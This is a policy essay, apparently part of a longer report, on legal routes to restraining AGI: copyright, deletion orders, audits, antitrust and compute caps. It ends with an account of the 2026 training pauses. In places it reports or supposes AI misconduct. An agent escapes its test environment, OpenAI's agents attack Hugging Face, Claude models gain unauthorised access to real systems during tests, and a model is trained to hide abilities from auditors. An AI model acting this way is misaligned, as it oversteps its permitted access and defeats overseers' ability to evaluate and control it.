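Copyright is a more serious threat to web-scale training because it protects the wording itself, so masking names doesn't help. In the United States, the dispute is mostly about fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

In June 2025, in a suit authors had brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them. He also ruled that keeping a permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

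The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the authors could in theory have won about $72 billion, which might have forced Anthropic to close. But the ruling also showed that developers could comply cheaply by buying the books. At $20 each, one copy of every book in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million. Anthropic paid because of how it got the books, and it remained free to train on them.

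Other judges have been less favourable to AI companies. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the writers suing it had presented too little evidence of market harm. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing work. Earlier that year, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Companies that build a direct substitute for what they copied are at risk under his reasoning, but Ross's tool was not generative AI.

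European courts have disagreed about whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that storing them in the weights infringed copyright. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. If the Munich view prevailed, copyright owners would have a stronger case for asking courts to order a model destroyed, as well as for compensation. Both rulings came from trial courts, and appeal courts can overturn them.

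### Deleting a finished model

The strongest remedy is to order a company to destroy its model, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already done with smaller systems. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had automatically switched on face recognition for most users and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC required the company to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes a similar, earlier demand in the Cambridge Analytica case. The remedy became more useful to the agency later in 2021, when the Supreme Court limited its power to recover money, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

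The FTC now seems less keen on ordering deletion. In March 2026 it settled, without a financial penalty, with OkCupid, a dating site that had passed users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted about three million photos after holding them for 12 years, along with the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", but he did not rule them out, Law360 reports.

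A regulator who wants unlawful data fully removed from a large language model has to demand that the whole model be destroyed. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot yet make a model unlearn particular information, because training spreads what the model learns across billions of weights. Instead, OpenAI blocks the information from the model's answers. The *New York Times* asked for models to be destroyed in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

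A deletion order would eliminate a finished AGI if nobody had copied it, but it would not stop the developer from building another. At the chip speeds used earlier, a company with 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training computation in just over two days and Grok 4's in about two months. If the company could lawfully replace the data, it would lose money and a little time. The order would also have to cover models that the company had trained on the deleted model's outputs, and it could not recall weights that a developer had already published.

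### Licensed data, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A strict consent rule enforced by deletion would be the strongest of these measures. Its effect on AGI would depend on whether developers can do without unlicensed text.

They can already build a modest general model that way. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or under an open licence. They trained two language models on it, each with seven billion weights, and found them competitive with Meta's early Llama models of the same size. The larger training run used two trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that is

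6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP,

or about 1/240 of the estimate for GPT-4. This result doesn't show that open text would be enough for a model at the state of the art, since DeepSeek-V3 trained on more than seven times as many tokens. A rich company could add licensed books, newspapers and its own customers' data. It would probably lose some ability at first, and smaller competitors would lose more.

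Developers can also train a model on text written by an existing one. If the law covers only who owns that text, a company could train a model on pirated books, have it write a trillion words and train a successor on those. To prevent this, the law would have to require tracing data back through earlier models, much as Aguirre's rule does for compute. Tracing would not stop a company that started from a lawfully trained model. In mathematics and programming, the company could use automatic checks to discard that model's wrong answers, so the successor might become better than the model that wrote its training data.

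Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. MuZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so its developers needed no permission from authors or photographers. Language models still need a large body of text before this kind of training works well, but much of their recent progress came from training after that stage, where a consent rule has the least effect. Such a rule could set developers back, perhaps by years if courts enforced it strictly, but I doubt it would prevent AGI. A company that already had a capable, lawfully trained base model could continue training it without permission from any more authors.

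### When an audit can stop a system

An audit is an examination of a system or a company against stated requirements, by somebody who did not build it. Both camps want audits, though the word covers anything from reading a company's paperwork to weeks of testing. An audit can stop a system only under three conditions:

- There is a standard that the system can fail.
- The auditor has access before anybody uses the system, including the developer's own staff.
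- The auditor, or an official who receives the report, has the power to forbid its use.

Suppose an auditor finds that an agent escapes from its test environment in 3% of attempts. If no standard sets a maximum rate, the company can call 3% acceptable. If its engineers have been using the agent for two months, it may have escaped already. And if nobody can forbid its use, the company can ignore the finding and keep using the agent.

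The EU's AI Act is strongest in the power it gives regulators to forbid models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

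The Act's standard is much vaguer. It sets no maximum for the systemic risks that developers must reduce, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lets each company decide how much risk to accept. The access also comes too late for AGI, because the Act mostly doesn't cover internal use.

American states are also considering audits. Illinois's SB 315 would restrain developers most if its auditors judged models against a fixed limit. If they only checked whether a company had followed its own safety plan, a company could pass by promising little. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry that AI auditors would have to join. A registry could help keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not give the remaining auditors a standard to apply, access to unreleased models or the power to block them.

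The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, satisfies none of the three conditions. The companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, points out that no auditor could ever prove a company had broken a promise in those words. The firmest commitment is that the companies "will meet regularly" to write standards, so the standards an auditor would need do not exist yet.

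Independent evaluators who work inside AI companies have the best chance of seeing a model before anyone uses it, if the companies give them the promised access. They can warn managers or the public, but the companies have not given them a veto. Amodei's proposed law would give the authorities a veto, and the evaluators could supply the evidence for using it. The law would still have to define which results are unacceptable.

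Even an audit that met all three conditions would allow any AGI that passed it. To prevent AGI, legislators would need a standard that every AGI fails, such as a rule that no system may be able to carry out a research project without human direction. The audit would then enforce a ban on an ability, and because a developer could train its model to hide that ability, auditors would need access to the training process as well as the finished model.

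### The checkbox problem

Ethics critics have themselves warned about weak audits. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues feared that regulation could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". They wanted documentation because regulators would otherwise lack information, but only as one step in a wider evaluation. In 2023 there was no stable standard for testing general models, and they argued that industry should not write one without civil society and independent researchers. They also pointed out that a facial recognition system can score well overall and do much worse for racial minorities, so a discriminatory product could pass a simple accuracy test.

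New York City's experience with hiring software supports the warning. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to screen applicants have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The law sets no limit on how differently a tool may treat men and women, or people of different races. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Some of the others may not use such software, but the law largely lets employers decide whether their tools are covered. An employer that publishes a bad result can keep using the tool unless somebody sues under another law.

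## Antitrust action against AI companies

Many ethics critics want governments to use antitrust law against the largest AI companies. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, restricts mergers, monopolies and agreements between rivals that leave customers worse off. An AI company that passes every audit keeps its chips, customers and plans, but antitrust action could take some of these away.

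### The case for a break-up

The AI Now Institute argues that developers got better models by adding data and compute, which entrenched the few companies that already controlled both, along with the routes to customers. Claims that AGI is close then keep investors paying for more. Turning this into a way to stop AGI takes four premises:

1. Very large general models depend on a few companies that own cloud services, chips, data and popular products.
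2. Those companies pay for the models largely because the models bring business to the rest of the company.
3. Separating the businesses would remove both the money and the motive.
4. Nobody else would supply them.

There is good evidence of the dependence. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and shares in its revenue until 2030, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025) reports that Britain's competition authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

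*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), a report by the FTC's staff, examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The contracts required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. A cloud company could therefore recover part of its investment as revenue and still own a share of the developer. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that such terms could make it expensive for developers to change cloud provider and could leave other AI companies short of computing power and engineers.

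The cloud business explains less of the motive for building general AI, since OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement discussed human-level AI four years before Microsoft first invested.

### Merger review, separation and access rules

Merger review lets an agency challenge a purchase before it goes through. In September 2026 Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked, for $12.93 billion. Justice Department officials have since asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that they are also examining Nvidia's wider conduct, including whether it unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. These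 inquiries may not lead to a lawsuit. Small developers might welcome a decision to block the purchase because it would keep Hugging Face independent, but it would not reduce the number of chips that OpenAI and its rivals have.

Companies can arrange deals that are hard to treat as mergers. In 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers, an arrangement the Justice Department has examined. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 and 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic, did not qualify for a merger investigation.

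Structural separation goes further by forbidding one company to own two kinds of business. Congress separated commercial from investment banking this way in 1933. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, 2024) proposes similar rules for the layers of the AI industry. A law might, for example, bar a company that rents out computing power from owning a developer of AI models. Google would then have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models.

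A court can break up a company under existing antitrust law, but only after finding that the company violated it, and American judges have been reluctant to do so. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had found that the company held illegal monopolies. She imposed rules on its conduct instead, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Judge Amit Mehta had refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser a year earlier, in the case about its search monopoly.

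In November 2024, as part of its search antitrust case against Google, the Justice Department asked the court to make the company sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would hurt its ability to compete. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that a forced sale might have unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

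Access rules, a milder option, could require cloud and chip companies to serve all developers on the same terms, or forbid contracts that tie a developer to one supplier. Mehta's order, for instance, bars Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. By design, such rules make it easier for new companies to enter the market. They are a poor way to stop AGI because more companies could then train large models.

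### Who could still pay?

Suppose a developer wanted to train a model with as much compute as Grok 4, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, on rented H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the run takes

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> chip-seconds,

or about 350 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $700 million. (The earlier calculations for chip clusters assumed 8-bit numbers and a speed about two and a half times higher, which would bring the cost down to roughly $280 million.) The same method gives about $4 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek itself reported $5.6 million for its final run at the same hourly price, so the estimate is at least of the right order.

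A developer doesn't need to own a cloud business to find $700 million for the run. Anthropic agreed to pay more than twice that to settle the authors' copyright suit, and it can now raise money on the stock market. OpenAI has filed for a stock market listing. Meta pays for its models mainly with advertising revenue, so a rule separating cloud services from models might not affect it. SpaceX could fund its AI business from its other income, and an AI developer split off from Google could sell shares as Anthropic did. At least five American companies could plausibly pay for the run after a break-up, and some Chinese companies probably could too.

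The final training run is only part of the cost. Developers also pay for staff, failed runs and many experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and models it did not release. Later models also cost more. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they will reach 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP two years after Grok 4. A run of that size would cost $14 billion at the same speed and price. Newer chips would reduce the cost, but fewer independent companies could pay it, and they could not afford many failures.

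Breaking up AI companies could delay the most expensive projects but would be less likely to prevent them, because better methods make a given ability cheaper to develop. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a system that costs $14 billion to train today would cost about $500 million in three years.

Separation might also strengthen the motive to pursue AGI. Microsoft could abandon AGI and still sell cloud services and office software, while a company that only develops models has little else to offer investors. If the AI Now Institute is right that promises of AGI attract investment, an independent developer would have more reason to make them. AGI projects could suffer more if investors lost faith in them than they would from separation. The Institute cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce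 AGI, but companies have continued to raise enormous sums since then.

### More rivals and a harder race

Many safety advocates would expect a break-up to make things worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do, because it takes the lead if they slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

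Coordination gets harder as the number of companies grows. If each company has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, with three companies and 35% with ten. In practice, a company that sees a rival cheat will probably follow, which makes a large group even less stable.

Critics can reply that companies are already racing, even though there are only a few of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He wants outsiders to set the rules, and objects in particular to letting Amodei set them, whose company was winning the race. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that governments can use the belief that somebody will build AGI anyway as an excuse to do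 nothing.

Gebru hopes for a different kind of competitor, small companies that share data and offer their services together. In her AI Now Institute interview, she describes small African language-technology companies whose investors told them to close when Meta announced a single model that translates 200 languages. DAIR is building its own small computing cluster for similar reasons. It calculated that it could buy for $400,000 what costs almost $2 million a year to rent from a cloud company.

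Karpf is right that concentration has not prevented a race, but his remedy is regulation. Breaking up the large companies without regulation would let the race continue with more competitors. The small companies Gebru discusses would not join it, because they don't want to build AGI, but the separated parts of Google or Microsoft would still employ people who do. Antitrust action could give the small companies a better chance of surviving, which would be a benefit whether or not it affects AGI.

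Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the company in the lead, a conclusion that serves his own interests. He also accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real".

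### When rivals agree to slow down

Antitrust law can hinder safety advocates even if nobody breaks up a company. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in June 2026, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. The proposals made that autumn for rivals to agree on limits face the same difficulty.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it, but treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without this weighing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see a joint slowdown by AI companies as a cut in output, in which case even a compelling safety reason would probably not make it legal.

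In the 1970s, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that defendants may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that said competition was making AI too dangerous would be making nearly the same claim.

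Lawyers disagree about how far antitrust law restricts agreements to slow AI development. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their legal position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed shared safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight likewise distinguishes a promise to slow down together from joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is legally safer, but it would not stop a company from continuing towards AGI after finishing its safety work.

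A shared safety standard can also harm the public if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes and then agreed to do no better than the law required. AI developers who agreed that one monitoring method was enough might be doing something similar.

### Exemptions and guidance

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety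 with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

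David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made a similar accusation about compute thresholds. According to *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, an opinion article in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, he said Anthropic was lobbying for regulation to begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, although leading models now take about 10<sup>27</sup>. A start-up that fine-tuned an open model above the lower figure might then face the same duties as Anthropic. The complaint has some merit if crossing the threshold brings expensive paperwork. But a low threshold would also catch dangerous models that efficient methods had made smaller, so lobbying for one does not prove a bad motive.

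Officials have been more willing to offer guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can already describe a plan to the department, which then says whether it would object. Clearer advice would help, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one after the comment period closed in May, according to AI Central.

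Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance could be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried less about the companies' motives than about whether the agencies had enough expertise, and doubted that competition officials should weigh safety against competition at all.

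The most likely model for guidance is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. By the same reasoning, AI companies could tell one another about a flaw that lets agents escape from a test environment. The statement does not cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so states and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a private plaintiff that wins can recover three times its losses. Legal 500 reports a lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow the technology down.

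Lawfare suggests that Congress create safe harbours for cooperation on safety, or copy the exemption it enacted for sharing cybersecurity information. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the agencies had announced an exemption for a joint slowdown.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing a limit itself. Companies that obey a legally required compute cap have not made an agreement with one another, and the Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby together for a law that would restrict their own industry. A company may also slow down alone. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). That decision needed no antitrust waiver, but it left Anthropic's rivals free to keep training.

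## Each rule applied to the same five developers

Anthropic's delay was voluntary, so it is weak evidence of how a rule would affect a developer who wants to continue. Suppose five developers are each looking for a lawful way to build AGI.

- The in-house lab is a company that trains a general model with 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and never sells it. Its own engineers use the model to design the next one.
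- The relabeller trains a general model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and sells it as a coding assistant.
- The small team has found a better training method. It gets the same abilities from 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which 100 H100s can perform in about 94 days, and then sells access.
- The ministry is a defence ministry that trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a military data centre.
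- The assembler buys 300 narrow models, each trained with 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for one approved job. It adds software that breaks a task into steps and passes each step to a suitable tool, and it sells the resulting agent.

This section assumes that all five developers will succeed unless a rule prevents it. The small team's method is hypothetical, but if training became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to train the relabeller's model would fall to the small team's level in about five years.

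In the table, the two caps come from a treaty with chip monitoring. The other rules are national laws that exempt the military, as the EU's AI Act does. "Stops" means that the developer can't lawfully finish the system, whether or not officials would notice a violation.

| Rule | In-house lab | Relabeller | Small team | Ministry | Assembler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Stops | Does not reach | Does not reach | Stops | Does not reach |
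| Cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Stops | Stops | Does not reach | Stops | Does not reach |
| Aguirre's strict liability | Raises the cost | Raises the cost | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Ban on models without a specific purpose | Stops | Stops | Stops | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Consent for all training data | Delays | Delays | Delays | Does not reach | Raises the cost |
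| Audit before sale, with power to refuse | Does not reach | Delays | Delays | Does not reach | Delays |
| Antitrust separation | Delays | Raises the cost | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach |

No rule stops more than three of the developers, and none stops the assembler.

### Why the results differ

The in-house lab has no customers, so a rule that takes effect at sale doesn't apply to it. Strict liability applies, but the lab pays only if its model harms somebody outside the company and the victim sues. Both caps forbid the training run, and officials could find a run of that size fairly easily, since it would occupy about 160,000 H100s for a year. The purpose ban is less reliable, because the lab could register its model as a tool for its own engineers.

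The relabeller's model took a fifth of the compute that the high cap allows but 200 times what the low cap allows, so the low cap stops it and the high cap doesn't. The purpose ban stops it only if officials test the model instead of trusting the label. If they accepted the label, the ban would stop hardly anyone, because the in-house lab and the small team could relabel their models too.

The small team is below both caps and far below the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at which Aguirre's liability scheme could begin. The purpose ban still applies, since it doesn't depend on how much compute went into the model. But officials would have trouble finding the team, because its chips fit in a shipping container and it has no reason to tell anyone about the model until it has something to sell.

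The full agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors another way to stop the small team. Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs approval, and 100 chips have to be in a monitored building, so inspectors could refuse the run even though it is below the cap. The team could avoid the monitored buildings by using only 16 chips, but the run would then take about 19 months. Running without approval would still break the rules, but the team would be much harder to catch.

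Only the caps apply to the ministry, because a government can exempt its own projects from a national law. In the United States, people already cannot sue the government for strict liability under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Supreme Court held this in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from the sonic boom of military aircraft.

Even a compute cap may not cover governments at first. Aguirre's plan starts with the American executive branch asking companies to stop runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a request that would not bind the Pentagon, and adds an international agency later. Scher and colleagues expect every country to want proof that the others have no secret project, so their draft supports independent checks by the United States and China. They also warn that if only those two countries stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

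The assembler escapes most of the rules because they apply to one model at a time. Each of its tools has an approved purpose and took too little compute to need monitoring. *Keep the Future Human* does define a measure for the whole system, output compute, which counts the training of every network that contributed to an answer. All 300 tools come to 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and an answer that used 112 of them would exceed 10<sup>24</sup>. But Aguirre's caps limit training compute and running speed, so legislators would have to cap output compute as well. Even then, a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would not stop the assembler, whose total is 0.3% of that.

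It is doubtful that anyone could build AGI from narrow tools. Part of the system has to understand the task, choose the steps and notice when a step fails, and today's agents generally use a general-purpose model for this. If the assembler did the same, the purpose ban would apply to that model. But the ban would also give a company a strong reason to try to build the system without a general-purpose model.

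A rule against joining tools could also catch an arrangement that ethics critics favour. In her AI Now Institute interview, Gebru suggests that small language-technology organisations offer their tools through a single interface, so that a customer can get both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages in one place. Like the assembler's agent, this puts many narrow tools behind one interface, but each tool does only what the customer asks, while the agent chooses its own tools and then acts. Aguirre's test for strong autonomy would usually separate the two, since it depends on whether a system can carry out long tasks without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to.

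### Where the rules help each other

A compute cap can stop a huge model that nobody outside the company has seen, but it misses small, efficient ones. A ban based on intended purpose covers those, but inspectors have to examine the models to enforce it.

The compute cap and the intended-purpose rule would also be easier to enforce together. Officials who track chips for the cap would know which companies own a hundred or a thousand of them, so inspectors enforcing the purpose rule would know where to look. If those inspectors found a small model with surprising abilities, they could warn the treaty's council that its cap was too high.

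Aguirre and Gebru describe nearly the same kind of acceptable system. A model that looks for tumours in medical scans would qualify for Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow AI, and it would also be what Gebru calls "a specific tool for a specific context". If a system doesn't qualify, Aguirre's scheme may still let its developer proceed by accepting strict liability, while a purpose ban would forbid the system.

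Aguirre and Gebru would also disagree about some narrow systems. Face recognition has a limited task, so Aguirre's scheme could leave it under ordinary liability law. Gebru lists it among the "bad things" in her field, computer vision. A combined law would need separate rules for narrow systems that harm people, because neither a compute cap nor a ban on general AI would provide them.

A low cap would give ethics critics part of what they want. Gebru objects to "one giant model for everything" and says the large companies have no incentive to develop methods that use fewer resources. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would give them that incentive. It would also allow DAIR's computing cluster, because DAIR's $400,000 would buy at most 12 H100s at the 2025 price, and the limit outside monitored buildings is 16.

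But Gebru also rejects building "ChatGPT, but with fewer resources", because a small chatbot still has no well-defined task. The small team is building something very similar, and a cap doesn't stop it. Someone who shares her objection therefore needs a purpose rule even if the cap is low.

Liability could cover mistakes by the officials who apply the other rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under Amodei's proposed law, companies would remain liable in tort even if they met the new safety requirements. Aguirre would eventually let compliance serve as a safe harbour. Amodei's version seems better because an inspector may approve a dangerous system by mistake, and the victims would still need compensation.

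Training-data records would help the purpose inspectors, but antitrust separation would add little and might give them more developers to watch.

### The smallest combination

Two rules could cover all five developers:

1. A treaty caps training compute for companies and governments, and officials enforce it by monitoring chips.
2. Every country in the treaty bans general systems that can act on their own at the level of human experts. Officials test what a system can do, whatever its label, and the ban covers connected tools as well as single models.

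The cap stops the in-house lab and the ministry, and the ban stops the other three. This ban is narrower than the one in the table because it would permit a general chatbot with little ability to act. That would disappoint Gebru, but stopping these five developers doesn't require banning every general model.

The ban could also cover the ministry if the treaty applied it to governments, but foreign inspectors would then have to test a secret military model. They could detect a very large training run from chip records and satellite images without seeing the model, so the cap is a more realistic way to restrain a ministry.

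The cap would have to be 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because under a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> the ministry could copy the relabeller and train its AGI with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Even within the lower cap, the ministry could use the small team's method. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would make such a method less likely to exist. Adding them brings the combination to three rules, and it still depends on nobody developing the method in secret.

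The ban would probably forbid more than it first appears to, because it also covers systems that people can easily turn into agents. Aguirre did not consider GPT-4 strongly autonomous, but many of the best models of 2026 might fail his test. Developers might have to build chatbots that nobody can easily turn into agents, and it is unclear how they would do this.

### Lawful uses lost and powers granted

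People would lose access to future models and to some existing ones. Scher and colleagues want to preserve "current, safe AI applications", and their cap alone would let people keep using the models they have. Under the ban, companies would lose the general agents they already use to write software or do research. Scientists would also miss any discoveries that better general models might have made. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades.

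The rules would also affect people who have no interest in AGI. A university department with three servers of eight H100s each would have to keep all 24 chips in a monitored building. A software company might need approval before connecting several ordinary AI tools, because the combination could count as a general agent. Scher and colleagues expect costs to industry and financial markets, and accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

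Chip monitoring would give governments surveillance powers, and at first inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The ban would also let governments examine models inside companies of any size, and officials would decide how general a product may be. An official could abuse that power to protect a favoured company from a competitor.

Legislators could reduce the intrusion by exempting small companies, but then they would miss the small team. They could also ignore connected tools until someone shows that such a system can rival a general model. The second concession seems reasonable, because the assembler is the least plausible of the five cases and a rule against it would affect a lot of ordinary software.

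Whether the combination is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. A reader who agrees may find all these drawbacks tolerable, but someone who thinks AGI is imaginary would be accepting a large surveillance system to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

### The law in December 2026

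No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to forbid a company to train a general model.

The EU's AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company treats people worse because of unrelated behaviour. Its rules for general models impose duties on developers but don't forbid anyone to train one.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Federal export controls restrict where chips may go but don't limit what an American company may train. The White House Accord has no legal force and, according to a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

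China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public. The in-house lab would therefore fall outside those rules, as well as most of the EU's.

Privacy and copyright law can make a particular training run unlawful because of its data, but a company with the right to use its data could still train a general model. No current law seems to ban training general models, since Amodei is asking Congress for a power to block training, and the nonprofits that want a court to halt AGI are relying on a general law against unfair competition.

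All five developers could therefore have begun work lawfully in December 2026, if they had the chips and the right to use the data. The relabeller would have had to meet the AI Act's duties if it sold its model in Europe, because 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

### The pauses of 2026

Although no law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted or delayed training twice in 2026.

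Anthropic's first pause came after it disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a broader pause in the training of unreleased models. The narrower account is probably more accurate because it specifies which work stopped and which resumed.

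CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the outside tests and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

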